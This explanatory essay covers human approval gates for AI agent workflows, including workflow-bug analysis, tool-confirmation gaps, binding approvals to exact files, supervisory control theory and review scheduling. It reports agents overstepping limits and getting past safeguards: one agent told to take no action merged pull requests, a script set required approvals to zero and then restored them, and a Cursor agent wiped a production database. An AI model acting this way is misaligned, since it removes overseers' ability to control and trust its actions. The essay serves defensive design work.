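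The search also treats every branch as possible, so some of the routes it reports may never occur. If the workflow can add steps while it runs, the software has to check the new graph too.

### When the graph looks right but the workflow is wrong

A workflow can have a gate that comes too late. One of Agentproof's sample rules requires approval after a deployment (the release of new software to its users), so a workflow that deployed first and asked for approval afterwards would satisfy it.

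Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, collected 861 problem reports from 13 frameworks and classified 783 as workflow bugs, meaning faults in the workflow's own logic. Only about a quarter were visible in the graph's shape. The rest involved step behavior that the graph's arrows didn't show. For example, two parallel steps might overwrite each other's results, or a confirmation might come before the agent had produced anything to confirm. In one report, a pause for the user's input failed to wait the second time it ran. A search for routes around the gate would miss this bug, because the workflow does pass through the gate.

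Chen and colleagues built an analyser called APSIS that adds some of this information to the graph, such as which inputs a step needs, how parallel results combine and what a step's role allows. It then looks for 12 types of bug. One rule flags a request for human input that the workflow can reach before any agent has done any work.

APSIS flagged 84% of 135 faulty workflows from six frameworks, each paired with a corrected version, and 91% of its warnings were correct. With rules about the graph's shape alone, it flagged only 50%. The improvement over those rules was smaller in the category that includes misplaced confirmations, where the share flagged rose from 78% to 89%.

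Half the workflows in this test were faulty, so the 91% might overstate how well APSIS would do in practice. APSIS also flagged about 8% of the corrected versions. If only one workflow in ten had a bug and these rates stayed the same, little more than half of its warnings would be correct. APSIS could still be useful to a developer, since it checks a workflow in less than a second and identifies the step responsible for each warning.

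APSIS also found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 public code repositories. The maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. One workflow returned its final revision without sending it through the reviewer. In another project, several runs shared one slot for the run ID, so an approval could resume the wrong run.

### When each side expects the other to ask

A developer whose workflow passes a tool call to other software may assume that this software will ask the user to confirm the call. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The application that runs the agent can ask the user before it passes on a call. The server that provides the tool can also ask, but usually only if the application can relay the question.

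Yao and colleagues found that 32 of 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits had no approval step by default. They also paired a sample of destructive tools, such as those that delete data or move money, with the 25 applications in this group. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool could run without a human decision.

The servers rarely made up for this, since an estimated 90% of destructive tools had no confirmation step of their own. Most of the rest relied on a setting such as "confirm=true", which the model can switch on itself. Yao and colleagues also examined 168 destructive tools that asked the user for confirmation by default. When the application couldn't relay the question, 100 of them fell back on a setting that the model controlled, and another 30 ran without confirmation.

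Some server developers skip their own check because they expect the application to ask for approval. If every application asked before using any tool not marked as read-only or non-destructive, the share of unapproved pairs would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But among tools that looked destructive but weren't, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%, and people tend to read prompts less closely as they add up.

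These figures describe default settings, which users can change. They count pairs of tools and applications, so they don't measure how often agents take destructive actions without approval. The unapproved share also depends on which applications are included, and adding seven closed-source products lowered it to 47.5%.

### Approving one file and sending another

A workflow can have a working gate on every route and still send something that nobody approved. Suppose the developer of the corrected invoice workflow adds another retry step, which rebuilds and resends report.csv if the mail server rejects it as too large.

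This workflow would pass the deletion test, because the only way to reach the new step is through the send, and the search can't reach the send without the review. But the retry sends a different file from the one the person reviewed.

An approval therefore has to apply to a particular version. Programmers have the same problem with pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague reviews before someone merges them into the shared code. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced that an approval would count only towards the pull request that the reviewer approved. GitHub also extended an optional protection that cancels old approvals, so that it also cancels them if the change is based on a different version of the shared code after the review.

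*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines how such rules worked at Manji's own startup, where coding agents prepared most of the changes. In the two weeks from 3 October 2026, people and agents merged 263 pull requests into the main code. Each had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the pull request author's, both for the exact version merged. In a slightly longer period, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because the code had changed after the review.

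The rules didn't cover the temporary branches where agents prepared their work. On 14 October, an agent merged seven pull requests on these branches in 58 seconds. Six had approvals only for earlier versions, and their tests didn't start until about 8 to 11 minutes after the merges. The tests passed, and an engineer approved the combined change again before it reached the main code. The final gate therefore worked, though Manji couldn't establish how closely the engineer had examined the combined version.

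An approval can also take effect before the conditions written in it are met. An engineer approved two changes "with one precondition", but GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals. Both changes went into the main code before anyone had met the condition.

### Four conditions for an action to go ahead

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose checking that the approval matches the action immediately before the action is carried out. Only a small program called a commit adapter can carry it out. The system records decisions in a ledger that it can add to but not alter. At the start of each transaction, the system fixes the version of the approval policy and the set of past records that the transaction may rely on.

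The adapter goes ahead only if the action meets all four of these conditions:

| Condition | What must be true | What it could stop in the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Path | The workflow took a route in the checked plan, and that route includes a decision at a suitable gate | The workflow takes the repair branch and relies on an approval from a different branch |
| Policy | The decision used the policy version and past records that the system fixed at the start | The approval comes from before the company tightened its rules on sharing invoices |
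| Artifact | The file is exactly the one that the reviewer approved | A retry step rebuilds report.csv after the review |
| Reuse | If an old decision or an automatic rule replaces a new review, it meets its own requirements | The agent tries to use last month's approval for a new file with the same name |

To check the artifact condition, the adapter compares fingerprints, which are short codes that software calculates from a file's contents. If the reviewer edits the file, the ledger records fingerprints for the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.

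The system can reuse a decision only if the policy is the same, the context matches, and the original reviewer still has the necessary authority. It also writes a new record that links back to the original decision. If any of these requirements isn't met, a person has to review the action again.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar check. Before an action takes effect, a gate confirms that the permissions for the call, its protected fields and its effects all refer to the same action. It also uses up the permission for that call, so the agent can't use one approval to send two emails.

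### Why the agent must not hold the credential

None of these checks helps if the agent can act without the adapter. An agent with a command line and the company's email password could send report.csv directly. In effect, the graph would have an arrow from every step to the send, even though the developer never drew one.

Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the person who approved a merge used to hold the login that carried it out, whereas now a person may review the change in one place while an agent holds the login in another. In their design, only the adapter holds the credential (the password, key or token that authorises the action). A company could give the adapter a short-lived token for one action on one file, or block the agent's network access to the mail server. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that the company has taken some such measure, and don't test it. They note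 that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically leave the user's credentials within the agent's reach.

Chen and colleagues describe what can happen without this separation. A Cursor agent trying to fix a configuration error wiped a company's production database and every backup in seconds. Its credential gave it too much power, and the workflow had no human confirmation step. The company recovered the data from an internal snapshot that the agent had no information about.

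At the startup where Manji was technical lead, agents worked through Manji's GitHub account, which could approve changes, merge them and alter the rules. For 71 of the 263 merges, the only valid approval came from an agent using this account. Manji had made some of the decisions personally and left others to agents, but kept no record of which were which.

Agents had also used the account to suspend the rules. On 29 September, before the two-week period with full enforcement, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Written instructions also failed to prevent unwanted actions. An agent that Manji's team had told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests.

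Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, not counting their approvals, and letting only people change the rules. The startup had not yet made these changes when Manji finished the paper.

### How well tested is the design?

Bindschaedler and colleagues first tested the path check on 999 artificial graphs. It accepted every correct graph and rejected every graph with a missing gate, the wrong type of gate or a gate that covered only some routes. The test shows that the algorithm catches the faults they inserted, but not whether an agent could bypass the adapter. The graphs also contained no loops. To check a workflow with retries, a developer would have to write out a fixed number of attempts as separate steps.

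They then replayed 271,035 records of past decisions in code review, translation and writing assistance. For the 252,386 records that included the item under review, the recalculated fingerprint always matched the recorded one, so the software can reconstruct what the person reviewed when the data is available. None of the records included proof of the reviewer's authority, and nobody tested the system on a live workflow.

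The replay also tested rules that skip human review. One rule let short translations through if they came from a low-risk subject area and passed checks on terminology and structure. It skipped another 8.2% of the translation reviews, and in about 63% of those the human reviewer had made a different decision.

The reviewers in this dataset could approve a translation or edit it, so each disagreement with the rule was an edit to a translation that the rule would have published unchanged. Some edits may have been matters of taste. Others improved awkward wording or moved phrases, which the rule's checks couldn't assess. The ledger made it easy to trace the extra disagreements to this rule, but the adapter would still have let the translations through because they had passed the checks.

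### When nobody knows the graph in advance

Many agents choose their next step as they work, and APSIS can handle some of these cases. If the model chooses from a known list of steps, APSIS treats all of them as possible. If APSIS can't determine where an arrow leads, it assumes the arrow is unsafe.

An agent that can call any tool at any time can go from any step directly to any action. It could therefore bypass a gate placed earlier in the workflow and call the sending tool, so the gate has to be directly in front of that tool.

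*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a gate of this kind for agents that write code to carry out their tasks. Before the code runs, software scans it for sensitive tool calls. If the software finds one, it pauses and normally waits for approval. But a scan can find only the calls it recognises and might miss an email sent through a general-purpose command, so the agent still shouldn't have the email password.

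### A review that took place may still have missed the harm

These checks can show that somebody approved the right file at the right point, but not that the person understood what was in it. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) concludes that a required approval for running automated workflows on code written by agents "compels a click, not a demonstrated judgement".

The send can meet all four conditions even if the agent puts the raw invoice rows into report.csv before the review and the reviewer approves the file without opening it. Hossain and colleagues found that whether a reviewer notices such a problem depends partly on what the approval screen shows about the earlier steps.

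Manji asked the startup's two engineers when their reviews had made a difference. Both said it was when they tested a change against something outside the code under review, such as real data or extreme values. One had run a test five times on an agent's change, and it failed three times, although the automated check had passed. The same engineer said that reapproving unchanged code, after a routine update had cancelled the earlier approval, took "close to zero effort" and added little.

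## At which steps should limited review time be spent?

Engineers who reapprove unchanged code have less time for reviews that might find a problem. A useful starting point is the last step at which someone can still prevent the harm. A required review there can stop harm from any earlier cause. An earlier review is then worth the time only if it catches harm that this one would miss or prevents enough wasted work.

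### Working back to the last step that someone can block

One way to find that step is to use supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham developed in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987) for systems that change through separate events, such as factory lines. A supervisor watches the events and can block only some of them. For example, it can stop a machine from taking a new part, but not from breaking down.

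Suppose that in the invoice task the agent puts report.csv in an outbox, and a few seconds later the mail server delivers whatever it finds there. The company can control what enters the outbox but not what the mail server does next. The method then has three steps:

1. Mark every situation in which the harm has happened. Here, the auditor has the raw rows.
2. Mark every situation from which an unblockable event leads to a marked one, and repeat until there are no more to mark. This adds the situation where the raw rows are in the outbox, because delivery follows automatically.
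3. Block every event that leads from an unmarked situation to a marked one. Here, that means blocking the agent from putting the raw rows in the outbox.

An approval screen shown after the file is in the outbox would come too late, even though the auditor hasn't received anything yet. If the workflow's starting situation is marked, no supervisor can guarantee safety, and the company has to change the workflow itself.

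In mathematical terms, let *L* be all the sequences of events that could occur, *K* the sequences that the rules allow, including their beginnings, and Σᵤ the events that nobody can block. *K* is controllable if

*K*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*.

If an unblockable event can follow an allowed sequence, the rules must also allow the sequence with that event added. When *K* fails this test, it always has a single largest part that passes. A supervisor that enforces this part blocks no more than necessary.

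*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) illustrates this with a cat and a mouse that must be kept apart in a maze. The supervisor can lock every door except one, which lets the cat move between rooms 1 and 3. If the cat is in room 1 and the mouse is in room 3, they haven't met yet, but the supervisor can no longer stop the cat from reaching the mouse. The supervisor therefore has to lock a different door earlier, before the animals reach those positions. In the solution, whenever one animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the other in its own.

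*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the theory to tool calls, points out that a blocked event in the original theory doesn't occur. An AI agent, however, receives a refusal as an error and may propose the call again. If a reviewer catches a harmful request 75% of the time and judges each attempt independently, the chance that it gets through within three attempts is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. A gate that applies earlier refusals to repeated requests would avoid some of this risk and spare the reviewer from judging the same request again.

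### When two histories look the same

A supervisor may be able to block the right event but lack the information to determine when to block it. *On observability of discrete-event systems* (Lin and Wonham, 1988) deals with supervisors that can observe only some events. If two histories produce the same observations, the supervisor has to treat them alike. The rules are observable if, for any two such histories, every event that could follow both is either allowed after both or forbidden after both. A supervisor can enforce a set of rules exactly only if they are both controllable and observable.

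The rules in the invoice task aren't observable if the gate receives only the tool, the recipient and the file name, because both versions of report.csv produce the same request. A provenance record that distinguishes the two versions would solve this.

Without such a record, there may be no single best compromise. The company could forbid the agent from writing raw rows to a file and let it send reports freely, or it could let the agent write any file but send none of them. Each option permits something useful that the other blocks, so the company has to decide which it needs more. Ramadge and Wonham explain that a unique least restrictive solution exists with full information but need not exist without it.

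Missing information can also make a safe system slower. In an example from the survey, two vehicles share a one-way track with four sections, and the supervisor can't detect one of the moves between sections. To rule out a collision, it holds the second vehicle at the station until the first has reached the last section. Similarly, a reviewer who can't tell how an agent made a file may have to hold up legitimate work.

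### How often to check a long task

The theory shows where someone can stop the harm, but it doesn't compare the time a reviewer spends with the work an early check might save. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) model this trade-off in *When Should Users Check?*. Checking after every step takes a lot of time, but if a person checks only at the end, the agent may have to redo most of the task.

The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks. People usually began by *confirming* whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they *diagnosed* the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They *corrected* it by telling the agent what to change, then waited while the agent *redid* that step and everything after it.

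Suppose a person has verified the first *i* steps of a task and will next check after step *j*. T[*i*, *j*] is the expected time from then until the task is complete, and V(*i*) is the lowest value of T[*i*, *j*] for any choice of *j*. If each kind of work takes the same time at every step,

T[*i*, *j*] = *c* + *P* × V(*j*) + Σ *F*ₘ × [(*m* − *i*)*d* + *q* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*r* + V(*m* − 1)],

where the sum runs from *m* = *i* + 1 to *j*. The symbols mean:

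- *c* is the time to confirm a result, *d* to examine one step during diagnosis, *q* to correct a mistake and *r* to redo one step.
- *P* is the probability that steps *i* + 1 to *j* are all correct.
- *F*ₘ is the probability that the first mistake is at step *m*.

The person always spends *c* on the check. If everything is correct, the task continues from step *j*. If the first mistake is at step *m*, the person examines the steps up to *m* and corrects the mistake, and the agent redoes the work from there to step *j*. The schedule then resumes from step *m* − 1, the last step known to be correct.

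Dynamic programming solves this by starting at the end of the task and working backwards, using each answer to calculate the one before it. In their five-step example, Zhou and colleagues set the agent's chances of success at 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and count confirming, examining a step and redoing a step as one unit of time each. They leave out correction time because someone has to fix every mistake no matter when the checks happen.

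When only the fifth step remains, the check has to come after it. The step fails with probability 0.15, and the agent may fail again when it retries, so

V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)),

which gives V(4) = 1.53. With two steps remaining, checking after step 4 would take 3.06 units on average, whereas waiting until step 5 would take 2.39, so it is better to wait. Working back to the start gives this schedule:

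| Last step known to be correct | Next check | Expected time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |
| Step 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| Step 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| Step 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| Step 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |

If nothing goes wrong, the person checks only after steps 2 and 5. Checking after every step would take 8.96 units on average, and checking only at the end would take 9.68. The early check is worthwhile because there is a 51% chance of a mistake in the first two steps, and a mistake there would spoil everything after it.

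### Does the schedule help in practice?

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did two trials in each setting, one with the model's schedule and one with a single check at the end, plus a trial in which the agent made no mistake. The model's schedule reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred it.

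Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent's error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each check also took 38% less time on average, because people had to consider only the most recent steps.

The study probably overstates the saving. Six of the seven trials contained an error, but at the model's assumed accuracy rates, about a third of runs would have had none. In those runs, extra checks can only add time. More reliable agents would reduce the benefit further. In a simulation of a 16-step task where each step succeeded 99% of the time, the best schedule was a single check at the end.

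The exact position of the checks may also matter less than their number. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues compared their schedules with ones that placed checks at random. The best random policy had about the same number of checks as theirs and took only slightly longer.

### What the checkpoint model leaves out

A schedule that saves time can still be unsafe, because the model's only measure of a mistake is the time it takes to find it and redo the work. One task in the first study was to turn scanned invoices into a spreadsheet and email it. A check at the end comes after the agent has sent the email, and redoing the spreadsheet doesn't retrieve the copy already sent. Zhou and colleagues leave irreversible harm to future work, but they suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

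The model also assumes that people recognise a mistake when they check. In 5 of the 40 trials in the first study, participants failed to identify an existing error. Once a step passes a check, the model treats everything up to that point as correct. If a reviewer mistakenly approved a file of raw rows, later diagnosis would start after that file and never return to it.

Finally, the success probabilities account for ordinary errors but not for deliberate attacks. An attacker who knew the schedule could act during a long stretch without checks, or make the result look right at the next check. This makes the model more useful for scheduling checks on work that the agent can redo than for deciding whether to have a gate before the send.

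### A cost comparison

Irreversible harm needs a price of its own. The following comparison uses invented numbers, all in the same currency. Suppose each run of a workflow has a probability *p* = 0.02 of causing a harm that costs *L* = 5,000. With no review, the expected loss is *pL* = 100 per run. If a review costs *r* and catches a share *c* of the harm, the expected total is

*r* + *pL*(1 − *c*).

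The company could review the 40 inputs to each run, the final action as it appears in the request, or the final action along with its provenance. It could also combine input review with the provenance version:

| What people review | Cost per run | Share of harm caught | Total if harm costs 5,000 | Total if harm costs 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 40 inputs | 40 | 60% | 80 | 440 |
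| Final action, request only | 2 | 25% | 77 | 752 |
| Final action with provenance | 4 | 70% | 34 | 304 |
| Inputs, and final action with provenance | 44 | 88% | 56 | 164 |

At the lower loss, reviewing the inputs and reviewing the bare request have almost the same total cost, because input review catches much more but takes 20 times as much work. The final review with provenance is clearly the best option. Adding input review to it raises the total cost, because the company would spend another 40 to prevent only 18 of expected loss.

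If the harm costs ten times as much, the same 40 prevents 180, so doing both becomes best. The general rule is that an additional review is worthwhile if it costs less than

*pL* × (share that the other reviews miss) × (share of those cases that it catches).

With these numbers, input review is worth its cost when the harm would cost more than about 11,100. A company might therefore review the inputs for a large payment but not for a routine report.

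The table leaves out the cost of building the provenance system. At the lower loss, adding provenance to the final review saves 43 per run, so a system that cost 43,000 would pay for itself after 1,000 runs. Building it would make sense for a workflow that runs hourly but not for one that runs quarterly.

The result also depends heavily on the catch rates, and reviewers in the experiments described earlier caught from about 14% to 76% of harmful requests. Counting interruptions, as human-in-the-loop load does, helps to estimate *r* but not *c*.

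### When both reviews miss the same cases

The 88% in the table assumes that the two reviews make mistakes independently. The input review misses 40% of the harm and the final review misses 30%, so together they miss 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. But if the input review also misses every case that the final review misses, together they still miss 30%. The totals then rise from 56 to 74 at the lower loss and from 164 to 344 at the higher one, and the final review alone would have a lower total at either loss.

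The share of cases that both reviews miss is the share that one misses multiplied by the share of *those cases* that the other also misses. At the higher loss, the combination beats the final review alone only if input review catches more than about 13% of the cases that the final review misses. Input review's 60% catch rate across all cases doesn't show whether it catches that many of them.

Input review and provenance review are likely to miss some of the same honest mistakes. If the agent misreads an amount, neither the invoice nor the provenance record shows anything wrong. But an input reviewer might notice the instructions in a planted note even if the provenance record omitted the copying step.

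Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands gives some evidence that the human testers and the classifier tended to miss the same ones. The classifier allowed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused 6 of those. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Before paying for two reviews, a company could run both on the same test cases and count how many harmful ones both miss.

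### The cost of refusing good requests

Reviewers also stop legitimate work. If a review wrongly refuses a share *f* of harmless runs, and the delay from each refusal causes a loss of *D*, the total grows by (1 − *p*)*fD*. Suppose the final review with provenance wrongly refuses 10% of harmless runs. If *D* is 50, this adds only 4.90 per run, but if *D* is 1,000, it adds 98, and the total of 132 is worse than having no review.

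This formula doesn't capture what the agent does after a refusal, when it may remove the raw rows from the file, try another route or give up. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of safety checks for agents, argues that fixed detection and false-alarm rates are no longer enough once interventions change what happens next. A fuller model has to follow the whole sequence of decisions. The simple formula is still useful for ruling out poor options, but its catch rates should come from complete runs in which the agent can respond to a refusal.

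### Which stage should get the only review?

Sometimes a company has only enough expert time for one review per run. Whether to spend it on the stage with the most errors depends on whether the expert can fix them.

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) models a three-stage workflow that succeeds only if every stage is correct. The AI makes an error at stage *i* with probability *e*ᵢ, and the specialist who reviews that stage corrects an existing error with probability *h*ᵢ. If errors at different stages are independent, the review that raises the chance of success most is the one with the highest value of

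*e*ᵢ*h*ᵢ / (1 − *e*ᵢ).

Suppose the agent misreads an invoice in 10% of runs, writes a misleading summary in 20% and formats the file wrongly in 5%. Without review, it would succeed in 68.4% of runs. Checking the figures against the invoices might correct 90% of the reading errors, while reading the summary might correct only 30% of the misleading ones. Reviewing the figures would then raise the success rate to 75.2%, while reviewing the summary would raise it to only 73.5%, even though misleading summaries are twice as common as reading errors.

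A review can also give the specialist practice and provide feedback that improves the AI in later runs, so the step where review helps most today may not be the best choice over a year. For example, a company might spend some time reviewing the summaries if the corrections would teach the agent to write better ones. But these benefits are harder to measure, and they don't justify leaving an irreversible action without a gate.

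### Which cases should a person see?

When a workflow runs thousands of times, a reviewer may have time to check only a small share of the cases. Many systems send the reviewer the cases where the model is least certain. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tests whether this is the best use of review time, with budgets of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of cases.

The paper compares several ways of ranking cases before anyone reviews them. One uses only the model's uncertainty. Another is based on how close the decision is, given the value of each outcome, but not on whether a person would know anything more. A third is based on whether the person has something to add, but not on whether it would affect the outcome. The proposed score combines the person's likely contribution with the value of changing the decision.

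This score beat the closeness ranking at every budget in one of three reward settings, and led or tied at most budgets in a second. It had no systematic advantage in the third, which served as a control because human input had little chance to improve decisions. A more sophisticated ranking therefore helps only when people know something that could change the outcome.

In the invoice task, the agent might be unsure how to format a vendor's name but confident about a bank account number from a poisoned note. Ranking by uncertainty would send the vendor's name to a reviewer. The reviewer's time would be much better spent on the account number if the reviewer could check it against the company's records.

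### What factories can and can't teach

For decades, manufacturers have faced a similar problem in deciding where to inspect a product that passes through several workstations, each of which may introduce a defect. Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues (2018), in *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning*, describe the two extremes. Inspecting after every stage catches defects early but may cost more than it saves. Inspecting only the finished product is cheaper, but a defect from the first stage may mean repeating all the later stages.

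Dynamic programming has long been a common way to find an inspection plan. *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (Lindsay and Bishop, 1964) used it to choose both where to inspect and how much. However, each extra workstation doubles the number of possible plans. In *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems*, Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono (2011) count more than two million plans for 21 workstations. This is less of a problem for a short agent workflow, since 12 steps give only 4,096 plans, which a computer can compare quickly. Estimating the error rates and the severity of the harm is likely to be harder.

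The best steps to review can depend on how often reviewers make mistakes. Rezaei-Malek and colleagues call error-free inspection an unrealistic assumption, but many of the models they reviewed make it. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* (Ballou and Pazer, 1982) found that under certain conditions, known error rates significantly affect how many inspection stations are best and where they should go. Random variation in an inspector's performance mattered much less. For agents, this suggests that a rough estimate of a reviewer's average catch rate is more useful than a detailed model of how that rate varies.

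Intuitive rules may not be reliable either. In *Location of Quality Inspection Stations*, Peters and Williams (1984) tested five rules of thumb for placing inspections. For several of them, how well the rule performed was not associated with the condition that was supposed to make it work.

The comparison with factories has limits. An attacker may look for the steps that nobody reviews, whereas the inspection plan doesn't affect where defects occur. A cracked part is also defective as soon as the machine makes it, so an inspector can reject it at any later stage. But the raw invoice rows become a problem only when the agent proposes to send them to the auditor.
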